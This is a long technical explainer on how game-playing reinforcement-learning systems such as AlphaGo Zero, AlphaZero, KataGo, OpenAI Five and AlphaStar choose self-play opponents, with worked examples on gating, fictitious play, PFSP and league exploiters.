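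In the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the policy network trained against a pool of its past selves did not suggest moves, but it generated games to train a value network, which predicts the winner from a given position. Silver and colleagues collected 30 million positions, each from a different game. In each game, the supervised network played the opening moves, a random legal move followed, and the pool-trained network then played against an identical copy of itself to the end. A value network trained on these games worked better than one trained on the supervised network's play.

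### AlphaGo Zero's gate

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. A single network suggested moves and predicted the winner, and tree search chose every move in training. The system saved a checkpoint after every 1,000 training steps and tested it in 400 games against the best network so far, with 1,600 search simulations per move. A checkpoint that won more than 55% of them became the new best network.

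The best network generated all the training data by playing against itself, in batches of 25,000 games. The test affected only which network played these games. The learner kept updating its latest weights even when a checkpoint failed.

The learner drew its training positions from the most recent 500,000 games, or 20 batches, which could include games by several former best networks. Unlike in AlphaGo's pool, each of these networks had played only itself, so the data did not show how a newer network would fare against an older one.

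Training sometimes makes a network worse for a while. A gate helps keep such a network from generating the next games, where the learner may pick up its mistakes. Silver and colleagues set the threshold at 55% instead of 50% so that a checkpoint would not pass by luck alone. KataGo, an open-source Go program, has a looser gate that requires a new network to win at least 100 of 200 games (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The table shows the chance of passing each gate for a given true win rate, assuming independent games.

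| True win rate against the current network | AlphaGo Zero's gate (more than 220 wins in 400) | KataGo's gate (at least 100 wins in 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Below 0.01% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 53% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |

AlphaGo Zero's gate almost never accepts a weaker network, but it also rejects many stronger ones. A network with a true win rate of 52% would fail about nine times out of ten. While such networks fail, an older, slightly weaker one keeps generating the data.

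More test games would reduce the noise, but they would not show whether a checkpoint had only learned to counter the current best network, because it played that network and none of its predecessors. If the checkpoints cycled as in rock-paper-scissors, each would beat the one before it and pass.

Silver and colleagues saw steady progress in games between different versions of AlphaGo Zero, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. These results are evidence against a large cycle among AlphaGo Zero's versions. They provide little evidence about weaknesses that all the versions share, because a test match cannot reveal a mistake that neither network can exploit.

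### AlphaZero and the open-source projects

AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi, and dropped the requirement that a new network beat the current best one before generating training games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that was updated continually and always generated games with its latest weights. AlphaZero therefore trained against its latest self, as TD-Gammon had, but with search. In Go, it won a 100-game match against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40.

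The match shows that a program can reach that level without a gate, but not that removing the gate made it stronger, because AlphaZero also trained on batches twice as large and no longer used the symmetries of the Go board.

Developers of open-source programs had to choose between the two designs. Leela Zero, a Go project run on computing time donated by volunteers, already used a 55% gate when the AlphaZero preprint appeared, and kept it. A match from August 2019, posted in the forum thread *LZ's progression*, shows how noisy such a test can be. After 708 games, the candidate had won 390, or 55.08%, and the server listed the match as a pass. The candidate then won only 108 of the next 215 games, which lowered its score to 53.95%, and the server listed the match as a fail.

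Leela Chess Zero, a sister project for chess, at first required a new network to score 55% against the current one before replacing it. In *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, Linscott (2018) announced that a new network would pass unless it measured more than 50 Elo points below the current one, which corresponds to a score of about 43%. Another participant explained that small losses were within the statistical noise, and that a network learns faster and escapes local optima sooner if it soon plays the moves it has just trained on. The remaining test was meant to catch software bugs and networks that had overfitted their training data.

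Some participants in the same discussion objected to the change. One added up the results of three successive promotions (−46, −28 and −18) and asked why the project would accept a total loss of 92 points but reject a single network at −56. Another saw long dips in the project's rating graph after the change and wanted the 55% rule back.

Michel Van den Bergh replied that the graph was unreliable. If all networks were equally strong, half of them would still win their test matches by luck, and a project that promoted only the winners would record steady progress without its networks getting any stronger. The test games also used only a few openings, so the measured differences could not simply be added up.

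Direct matches didn't settle the dispute. On the graph, network 92 was about 130 points below network 83, but it came out about 20 points ahead when the two played a match. In another participant's match, which used prepared openings, network 94 was about 40 points behind network 83 after 64 games, but the standard error for so few games is about as large as that deficit.

KataGo's results suggest that other parts of training mattered more than the gate. Wu reports that KataGo surpassed the final network of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's method, with about one-fiftieth of the computation. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) recounts that ELF OpenGo had itself beaten professional players after two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs. Wu attributes KataGo's speed mainly to learning more from each game. For instance, its network predicts who will own each point of the board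 at the end as well as who will win, so it gets more specific feedback on what it misjudged. None of the improvements Wu lists as major widens the choice of opponents.

AlphaGo Zero used a strict gate, KataGo used a loose one and AlphaZero used none, yet all three became superhuman at Go. A strict gate is therefore not essential, but the programs differ in too many other ways to show which approach is best.

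### Why tree search does not replace a schedule

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo could do well against a single current opponent partly because search gave them a better training target than the results of games alone. In AlphaGo Zero, each simulation followed promising moves to a new position, had the network evaluate it, and used the evaluation to update the estimates for the moves that led there. The share of simulations that went to each move then became the target for the network's own move probabilities. The network's parameters θ were adjusted to reduce the loss

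l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of it, π is the set of move probabilities from the search, and p is the set from the network alone. The last term keeps the parameters small.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50%, B 40% and C 10%. The search then finds a strong reply to A, and of its 1,600 simulations, 300 go to A, 1,200 to B and 100 to C. The training target is then about 19% for A, 75% for B and 6% for C, so the network learns to prefer B. It can learn this even if its opponent would have missed the reply to A. Search therefore makes the agent less likely to keep playing a reckless move in training just because a copy of itself fails to punish it.

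Search can make an agent much stronger. The final version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

The replies in the search tree still depend on the network's own probabilities and evaluations. If the network assigns a very low probability to the refutation of a move, or misevaluates the position that follows, the search may never find it. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

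Search also improves the target only in positions that occur in the training games. AlphaGo Zero added variety by choosing the first 30 moves of each game at random, in proportion to the number of simulations each move received, and by adding noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. Wu's training runs for KataGo also varied the board size and some of the rules. These measures supply the randomness that Tesauro had called for and widen the range of positions. But both players in those games come from the same network, and neither looks for positions that the network misjudges. The attackers in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) did, and they beat KataGo.

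## How should games be divided among an agent's past selves?

AlphaGo's policy network trained against earlier versions of itself, drawn at random from a pool. In 1951, George Brown had already proposed learning from the whole history of one's opponents in fictitious play, a procedure for solving two-player zero-sum games. Most later rules for weighting past opponents either approximate fictitious play or deliberately depart from it.

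### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, two players play a game repeatedly. Before each round, each player works out how often the other has used each strategy so far and chooses a best response to those frequencies. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's version updated the players' beliefs in a different order from the textbook version. The example here uses the textbook version, in which both players update at the same time.

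In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock and then respond to the whole history of their opponent's play. They make the same choices throughout, so their histories are identical. After one round the history is all rock, and the best response is paper. After two rounds it is half rock and half paper. Against that mixture, paper scores 0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the players choose paper again. A learner that responded only to its latest opponent would choose scissors here. After three rounds paper and scissors tie, and the players switch to scissors because in this example they change strategy whenever there is a tie.

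| Rounds played | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Best response to that average | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | 1 / 1 / 0 | Paper | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 / 2 / 0 | Paper or scissors | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 / 2 / 1 | Scissors | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 / 2 / 2 | Scissors | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1 / 2 / 3 | Scissors or rock | 0.17 |
| 7 | 2 / 2 / 3 | Rock | 0.14 |
| 8 | 3 / 2 / 3 | Rock | 0.13 |
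| 9 | 4 / 2 / 3 | Rock or paper | 0.11 |

The players keep choosing each strategy three times in a row, and after n rounds the exploitability of the average is 1/n. How fast it falls depends on details such as how ties are handled. If the players repeat their last choice when there is a tie, the record after ten rounds is 1 / 3 / 6, and the exploitability is 0.3 instead of 0.1.

Brown conjectured that fictitious play solves every two-player zero-sum game, according to the lecture notes *Fictitious Play* (2025). *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved this for games with finitely many strategies. In these games, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium, so the exploitability of the average shrinks towards zero.

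The theorem is about the average of the players' choices, but the latest choice may not improve at all. In the example, the players choose a pure strategy in each round, and every one of those strategies has an exploitability of 1, from round 1 through round 9. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) treats convergence of the average as the weaker of two kinds. The stronger kind requires the players' strategies in each period to approach equilibrium, and fictitious play needs a modification to achieve it.

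It also matters that each choice responds to the average of past play. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always counters its latest opponent uses rock, paper and scissors equally often, so its average happens to be the equilibrium. If a win with rock is worth 2 and the other wins are still worth 1, the equilibrium becomes 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. The learner still follows the same cycle, so its average remains a third of each, which has an exploitability of 1/3. Fictitious play converges to the new equilibrium because the players respond to how much each strategy would have earned against all past play.

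### Learning the average with a neural network

In rock-paper-scissors, the average is a list of three frequencies. In a game with many moves, a player can follow the average of several policies by drawing one before each game and using it throughout. But storing every past policy takes a lot of memory, and averaging the policies' move probabilities separately at each position gives the wrong result.

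Suppose that two past policies have equal weight in a card game. One of them bets 90% of the time and always folds if the opponent raises. The other bets 10% of the time and always calls a raise. A player who has bet and now faces a raise is nine times as likely to be following the policy that folds, so the average policy folds 90% of the time in that position. Blending the two at that position alone would give 50%. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, give the general rule for two policies π₁ and π₂ with weights λ₁ and λ₂:

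σ(s, a) ∝ λ₁x₁(s)π₁(s, a) + λ₂x₂(s)π₂(s, a).

Here σ(s, a) is the averaged probability of action a in situation s, and x₁(s) and x₂(s) are the contributions of each policy's own moves to the chance of reaching s.

The formula suggests a way to learn the average from data. If an agent records whole games played by its past policies, with each policy used in proportion to its weight, the moves in the record occur in the right proportions. A network that learns to imitate those moves approximates the average policy. Fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver developed with Marc Lanctot in 2015, learns the average this way and replaces the exact best response with one found by reinforcement learning.

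The neural version, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), gives each agent two networks. One estimates the value of every action and usually picks the highest-valued one, which makes it an approximate best response. It trains on recent games. The other network learns to imitate the moves the best-response network has made throughout training, so it approximates the average policy. At the start of each game, the agent chooses the best-response network with probability η = 0.1 and the average network otherwise.

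If all agents always played their average policies, each would face the right opponents, but none would produce the best-response moves that the average network is trained to imitate. Playing the latest best response 10% of the time supplies those moves. Each agent therefore trains against opponents that play their historical average 90% of the time and their latest best response 10% of the time.

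The memory of best-response moves must also cover the entire history evenly. Heinrich and Silver used reservoir sampling to do this. Once the memory is full, the nth move enters with a probability equal to the memory's size divided by n, and replaces a random entry. After 20 million moves, each has a 10% chance of being in a memory that holds 2 million.

In Leduc poker, a game small enough to measure exploitability exactly, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, about what a table-based version of fictitious play achieves after 1,000 iterations. Training diverged when a sliding window of recent moves replaced the reservoir. With η = 0.5, NFSP stopped improving early.

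For comparison, Heinrich and Silver set η = 1, which removes the average network from play and leaves DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, playing against other current DQN agents. DQN's policy remained highly exploitable, and so did the average of its policies over training, which a separate network recorded without influencing the games. They attribute this to the narrow, fast-changing stream of games that agents produce when they play only their current best responses. The result is good evidence that averaging policies afterwards can't replace training against the average. It is weaker evidence against latest-self play itself, because DQN learns a deterministic policy and Leduc poker requires randomisation.

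In two-player limit Texas hold'em, NFSP lost narrowly to the three best programs of a 2014 computer poker competition, which many considered superhuman. It lost by 14, 17 and 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a fixed opening bet), while a player who always folds would lose 750 thousandths. NFSP's exploitability was not measured in this game.

### A uniform pool of checkpoints

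Most developers drop the average network and keep the old policies themselves. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes fictitious self-play as a best response to a uniform mixture of all previous policies. Researchers in evolutionary computation had already used pools of past opponents in the 1990s. An early example is Rosin and Belew's hall of fame, a method Nolfi and Floreano used to choose opponents for their robots.

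A uniform pool differs from fictitious play in two ways. First, the learner takes a limited number of training steps between checkpoints, so each checkpoint is at best an approximate best response to the pool. That may do little harm, since Heinrich and Silver cite a generalised form of fictitious play that has similar guarantees with approximate responses. Second, and more seriously, Robinson's theorem applies to the mixture of all the policies, but developers usually deploy the newest one, which can be easy to beat even when the mixture is hard to beat. In the table above, the mixture after eight rounds has an exploitability of 0.13, while the next policy, rock, has an exploitability of 1.

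Uniform sampling also gives the earliest, weakest checkpoints the most games over the whole of training. If a new checkpoint joins the pool after every round and all members are equally likely to be chosen at each moment, the first checkpoint plays in all of the learner's games in round 1, half in round 2, a third in round 3 and so on. By round 100 it has played about 5.2 rounds' worth of games, the 50th checkpoint about 0.7 and the newest 0.01.

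Developers can instead favour recent opponents. Heinrich and Silver simulated a version of this in exact fictitious play, where the average moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new best response. With a fraction of 0.1, the ten latest policies make up about 65% of the average, however long the training lasts, and performance in poker levelled off. With smaller fractions, performance improved more slowly at first but was better in the end. With a fraction of 1, each new policy is a best response to the latest opponent alone, and training did not converge in their tests. They suggest that a small pool in which new strategies replace old ones could have similar problems, because each replacement changes the mixture a lot.

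### Ignoring the oldest opponents

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, 2017) tested how far back the pool of past opponents should reach. They trained simulated bodies in contests with realistic physics. In one race, two four-legged "ants" each had to reach a goal behind the other. When they trained against the most recent opponent, one ant got ahead early and the other never recovered. Training was more stable against randomly chosen older opponents.

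They then varied the age limit in a sumo contest, in which an agent wins by knocking the other down or pushing it out of the ring. At iteration v, the learner drew its opponent's version from Uniform(δv, v), so a larger δ excluded more of the older versions. They trained four agents for each type of body and played them against each other, averaging the results over 30 checkpoints from iteration 3,000 onwards.

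| δ | Versions available at iteration 5,000 | Humanoid: wins / losses | Ant: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the latest | 25% / 53% | 34% / 41% |
| 0.8 | 4,000 to 5,000 | 40% / 40% | 36% / 42% |
| 0.5 | 2,500 to 5,000 | 63% / 17% | 36% / 41% |
| 0 | All | 35% / 54% | 50% / 32% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that training against the latest opponent was worst. It gave the lowest win rate for both bodies, but not the highest loss rate, because many of the remaining games were draws. Win rates are the fairer measure, because in training both agents received the same penalty for a draw as for a defeat. This penalty also means that the contest was not strictly zero-sum, so Robinson's theorem does not cover it. For the ants, however, only training against the full history stood out. The ant that trained against its latest self won 37% of its games against the δ = 0.8 ant and lost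 36%.

The best setting differed between the bodies. Bansal and colleagues' explanation is that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. Games against very early humanoids therefore teach almost nothing, and δ = 0.5 removes them. This explanation fits the results but isn't precise enough to predict the best δ for other games, so a developer would have to find it by trial.

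A pool of one agent's past selves can also be too narrow, whatever the value of δ. Bansal and colleagues noticed that after long training, agents did well against familiar opponents but not against opponents from runs with a different random start. They trained three policies together, so that each also played current and past versions of the other two. The best of these clearly beat the best of three separately trained policies for humanoids, but there was little difference for ants.

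### OpenAI Five's quality scores

A schedule can also reserve a share of games for the agent's latest version and spread the rest over past versions. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The 80% kept opponents at the agent's own level, while the 20% was meant to prevent forgetting, which OpenAI called "strategy collapse".

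The agent did not draw its past opponents evenly. Each past version i had a quality score qᵢ, and the system chose it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. Every ten iterations the current version joined the pool with a score equal to the highest in it. If the current agent lost to a past version, nothing changed. If it won, the system lowered that version's score:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ),

where N is the number of past versions and η = 0.01 is a learning rate (unrelated to the η of NFSP).

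Berner and colleagues do not explain the division by pᵢ, but its effect is that a version's score falls at a rate that depends on how easy the version is to beat, not on how often it plays. Let wᵢ be the agent's win rate against version i. In any one game against a past version, the chance that version i is chosen and loses is pᵢwᵢ. Multiplying this by the size of the reduction cancels pᵢ and gives an expected fall in the version's score of ηwᵢ/N per game. Without the division, two equally easy opponents would lose points at different rates if one were chosen more often.

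Suppose the pool holds 100 versions, and the agent beats one of them 90% of the time and another 50%. If these figures stay fixed, after 10,000 games against past versions the easier opponent's score has fallen by 0.4 more than the harder one's, and it appears about 67% as often. After 100,000 games it appears about 2% as often. The rule shifts the past-opponent games towards the versions the agent beats least, although new versions keep entering with the top score.

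The correction makes the scores of rarely chosen opponents change sharply. In a pool of 100, a version with a 0.01% chance of selection loses one point after one defeat, which cuts its weight to about 37% of what it was. Scores never rise, so if the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version regains its share of games only gradually, as the scores of others fall.

While the agent was improving quickly, old versions soon became too easy and dropped out of use. Later, when progress slowed, the agent played a much wider range of past versions. OpenAI Five later beat the world champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, though 29 teams found ways to beat it. It is unclear how much the 20% contributed. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they settled many details of the system without full ablations, which remove each part in turn to measure its effect.

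Developers still use simpler versions of the split. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated ants, robot arms and humanoids in games such as sumo and boxing. They picked the latest checkpoint as the opponent with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and otherwise picked an older one uniformly at random. A run of 70,000 updates with a checkpoint every 2,000 ends with 35 checkpoints, so at 0.8 each of the 34 older ones is by then the opponent in about 0.6% of games. The final agents won or drew more than half of their games against every checkpoint tested, which is evidence against serious forgetting. This doesn't show that the split was the right one, because they give no results for other probabilities.

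### Prioritised fictitious self-play

AlphaStar's developers tied the weights directly to the learner's results. Vinyals and colleagues observed that under uniform sampling, the agent wasted many games on opponents that it beat almost every time. In prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), the probability of drawing opponent B is

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C),

where x_B is the learner's current win rate against B, the sum runs over all candidates C, and f is a weighting function. They used two such functions:

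- f(x) = (1 − x)^p favours the opponents that the learner finds hardest, more strongly as p increases. This was AlphaStar's default.
- f(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents at the learner's own level. AlphaStar used it for agents that were struggling and for some of its exploiters.

If a learner wins 95%, 70%, 50% and 20% of its games against four past opponents, the hard weights with p = 2 are 0.05² = 0.0025, 0.3² = 0.09, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64. They add up to 0.9825, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64 / 0.9825, or about 65% of the games.

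| Weighting | Opponent beaten 95% | Beaten 70% | Beaten 50% | Beaten 20% | Learner's win rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 59% |
| 1 − x | 3% | 18% | 30% | 48% | 40% |
| (1 − x)² | 0.3% | 9% | 25% | 65% | 32% |
| x(1 − x) | 7% | 31% | 37% | 24% | 52% |

The same agent wins 59% of its training games under uniform sampling and 32% under the squared weights.

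Uniform sampling trains the learner to maximise its average win rate over the pool. Vinyals and colleagues describe the hard weighting as a smooth approximation of maximising the learner's worst result. Suppose each opponent is weighted by (1 − x)^p, where x is the learner's win rate against it, and the weights are updated as the win rates change. By calculus, small steps that improve the learner's weighted results move it in the direction that reduces the sum of (1 − x)^(p+1) over the pool. With p = 0, this is the sum of its loss rates, so reducing it raises the average win rate. With p = 2, it is the sum of their cubes, in which large loss rates count far more than small ones. As p grows, the worst matchup dominates the sum.

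Uniform sampling favours the uneven policy from the earlier example (95% against nine opponents, 0% against a tenth) over the even one (80% against all ten). But squared hard weighting strongly favours the even policy, because the uneven policy's cubed loss rates add up to about 1.00, compared with 0.08 for the even policy. Under this weighting, the uneven policy would also play its tenth opponent in about 98% of games. Vinyals and colleagues wanted this effect because a rare counter-strategy can be very strong, and an agent training against a uniform mixture could ignore it with little effect on its average win rate.

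If the tenth opponent is far too strong to learn from, almost all of those games are wasted. Weighting opponents by x(1 − x) is meant to avoid this. The weight is proportional to the slope of the Elo curve, so the most games go to opponents against which a small improvement changes the result most. But an opponent that the learner never beats gets no games, so this weighting can't fix the uneven policy's weakness by itself.

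Both functions also give no games to an opponent that the learner always beats. If the learner later forgets how to beat that opponent, its training games won't reveal the loss of skill. AlphaStar's developers therefore kept re-estimating the win rates, partly through separate evaluation games. No weighting can help against opponents that are missing from the pool.

| Rule | Main aim | Main risk |
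|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | An even match | Cycling and forgetting |
| Uniform over all past versions | Best average over the pool | Wasted games against weak versions; rare counters hardly matter |
| Uniform(δv, v) | Best average over recent versions | Forgetting anything older than the limit |
| 80% latest, 20% by quality score | An even match, with practice against difficult past versions | Slow reaction when the agent forgets |
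| PFSP, (1 − x)^p | Near the worst case over the pool | Most games may go to opponents too strong to learn from |
| PFSP, x(1 − x) | The strongest learning signal | No practice against opponents never beaten |

### Why the comparisons disagree

Bansal and colleagues found that training against the latest self was the worst of four rules, but *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* found it the best of three. Aalok Patwa trained Big 2 agents against the current policy, against a mixture that included up to 20 saved checkpoints, or against only the hand-written Smart strategy. Each agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of each test opponent. The results below are for PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm that did best in the study.

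| Training opponents | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against Smart alone did worse against Smart than self-play did, although with unlimited training it should produce a best response. Patwa hypothesizes that a fixed, deterministic opponent limits the games to a narrow set of positions. Patwa also suggests that the checkpoints used up games on opponents whose mistakes the agent could already punish.

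The gap between the current policy and checkpoints is small. Against Smart it is 2.9 percentage points, and with 1,000 games per test, the difference between two win rates near 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so variation between runs adds uncertainty. A second learning algorithm gave the same order, with gaps of 4 to 6 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

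However, the advantage of latest-self play could come partly or wholly from having more data. When the current policy held all four seats, the agent learned from the decisions in every seat. In checkpoint training, it learned only from the seats that the learner controlled, so the same number of games gave it less data. An advantage that came from extra data would still be useful in practice, but it would be little evidence about which opponents are best to train against.

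Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) report a third comparison in *Syllabus*, a paper on a software library for training schedules. They tested latest-self play, uniform sampling of past selves and PFSP on LaserTag, a simple two-player shooting game. After 65.5 million steps, the agents performed about equally well against an opponent that moved at random. Sullivan and colleagues say that longer training may be necessary. They also saved a copy only once every 800 updates in a run of 4,000, so the pools held only a handful of agents. In addition, a random opponent is unlikely to expose the cycling or forgetting that a pool should prevent.

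The training budget could explain part of the disagreement. Playing old opponents uses up games from the start, while forgetting hurts an agent only after it has learned something worth keeping. Patwa's agents played 320,000 games each on a laptop. Bansal and colleagues began measuring only after about 1.2 billion samples (3,000 iterations of 409,600), nearly 19 times as many as in the whole LaserTag run. Samples from different games aren't equivalent, but the contrast fits Patwa's suggestion that checkpoints might improve robustness in longer training.

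The games may also differ in how non-transitive they are. Old versions matter more in a game with strong cycles, because their styles may become effective again. Sumo may be such a game, since agents there learned both to charge and to step aside at the edge of the ring, but none of the three studies measured how non-transitive its game was. Big 2 also has four players, so the two-player theory that justifies training against an average does not cover it.

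The studies also differ in whether agents received a bonus for unpredictable play. Bansal and colleagues gave none, but Patwa used one when comparing opponents, after a separate test showed that it improved results. An agent rewarded for keeping several options open may have less need of old opponents to keep its play varied. This is a conjecture, because neither study varied the bonus and the schedule together.

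The conclusions these experiments support depend most on which opponents the agents were tested against. Bansal and colleagues' four agents met only each other, Patwa's agents met three hand-written strategies, and the LaserTag agents met random play. A schedule can do well on one kind of test and poorly on another. In AlphaStar's ablations, training against the latest self produced a high Elo rating but more forgetting. Of the experiments discussed here, only Heinrich and Silver's measured exploitability, in a miniature poker game. The sumo results rank four ways of choosing opponents, but they don't show that any of the resulting agents was robust. Attackers later beat agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained against their past selves.

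## How does AlphaStar's league choose opponents, and what did each part add?

A pool of an agent's past versions contains only strategies that the agent has already played. AlphaStar's league also included other agents, which trained alongside the main ones and searched for strategies that would beat them. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, raise an army and fight, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and makes thousands of choices before it learns whether it has won.

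DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) explains why the team built a league. Even fictitious self-play had not produced strong agents. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so a learner that only tries to win concentrates on those and drops the rest before it can play them well. The dropped strategies then look increasingly weak because the agents don't practise them. The team compares its solution to a player training with friends, who don't need to beat everyone and help most by exposing the player's flaws.

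### The three roles

DeepMind trained 12 agents at once: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of StarCraft's three races. Each agent trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. From time to time, DeepMind added a frozen copy of an agent to the league, which held almost 900 of these copies by the end. Vinyals and colleagues call the copies players. Only the three main agents were meant for use, and the nine exploiters were trained to help improve them.

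| Role | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% forgotten main players and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some older copies of them while it is losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
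| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time |

PFSP selects all opponents drawn from past players, with probabilities that depend on the learner's win rate against each one. To guard against forgetting, a main agent plays 15% of its games against older main players it can no longer beat and main exploiters that once beat it. If there are none, it plays those games against the latest version of itself, which brings self-play to half of its games.

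A main exploiter needs to beat only the current main agents, so it can ignore its own weaknesses. If its win rate against them is below 20%, it plays half of its games against older copies of the main agents, preferring those near its own level, so that it can work up to the current ones. After adding a copy of itself to the league, it returns to its starting parameters and looks for another weakness. At AlphaStar's training speed of about 50,000 steps per second, each attempt lasted at most about 22 hours.

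League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Main exploiters don't target league exploiters, so these can be fragile too. After each round, league exploiters usually continue training from where they were. If every round runs to the time limit, they restart about once every two days.

PFSP gives the main agent more practice against new strategies that beat it. For example, suppose the league has 300 past players, and the main agent wins 95% of its games against 299 of them. The other is a main exploiter with a new early attack, and the main agent wins only 25% of its games against it. Under uniform sampling, this exploiter would get 0.3% of the games against past players. With PFSP weights of (1 − x)², where x is the main agent's win rate, it gets 43% of those games, or about 21% of all the main agent's games. Once the main agent wins 80% of its games against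 the exploiter, the exploiter's share of the games against past players falls to 5%.

### What human games contributed

Every agent in AlphaStar's league started as a network trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players in the top 22%. Before league training, this network played better than 84% of ranked players.

Imitation matters because StarCraft strategies need many correct steps in a row. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few air units and uses them clumsily, it wins less often, so reinforcement learning trains it to go back to ground units. It is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of actions needed to use an air force well.

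After imitation training, human games kept strategies varied in three ways. First, training penalized an agent when its move probabilities diverged from those of the imitation network. Second, the main agents were often given a strategy from a human game, including its first 20 buildings and units, and earned extra reward for following it. Third, exploiters restarted from the imitation network, so each new search began with a wide range of human strategies.

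To measure the effect, Vinyals and colleagues used a simplified setting with one map, Protoss against Protoss, and runs of 10 billion steps. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) puts a main agent's full training at about 190 billion steps, so these tests were about a twentieth as long. Except when testing changes to the league itself, they used only main agents, which played half their games against their latest selves and half against opponents chosen by PFSP.

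| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for drifting from imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent, Very Easy, scores 418. Reinforcement learning without human games therefore produced an agent weaker than Very Easy. An agent that started from imitation and then learned freely scored only 84 points higher than one trained by imitation alone. The penalty and the human strategies together added another 520 points, more than any change of opponents did in the same set of tests.

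### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of adding exploiters in the same simplified setting. They rated the main agents by Elo and the whole league by relative population performance (RPP), a measure from Balduzzi and colleagues.

RPP treats a contest between two leagues as a game in which each side chooses one of its agents, possibly at random, and the chosen agents play. Let P be the table of win rates, where the entry in row i and column j is the chance that agent i of league A beats agent j of league B. If p and q are the probabilities with which the two sides choose their agents at the Nash equilibrium of this game, then

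RPP(A against B) = pᵀ P q.

This is league A's win rate when both sides choose as well as they can. Suppose each league has two agents:

| | Against B₁ | Against B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ wins | 90% | 30% |
| A₂ wins | 40% | 60% |

League A's best strategy is to play A₁ 25% of the time and A₂ otherwise, which wins 52.5% of games against either opponent. League B can limit it to that rate by playing B₁ 37.5% of the time, so the RPP is 52.5%, while the plain average of the table is 55%. Unlike an average, RPP doesn't change when someone adds duplicates or very weak agents to a league, because the equilibrium can leave them out. However, it doesn't detect weaknesses that no agent in either league can exploit.

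| Agents in the league | Elo of the main agents | RPP of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding main exploiters raised Elo by 153 points, and adding league exploiters raised it by another 131. Both additions also raised RPP, but those gains are harder to interpret because they could come from the exploiters playing as specialists as well as from a stronger main agent. The Elo gains are better evidence that exploiters improved the main agent, which is the one people would use.

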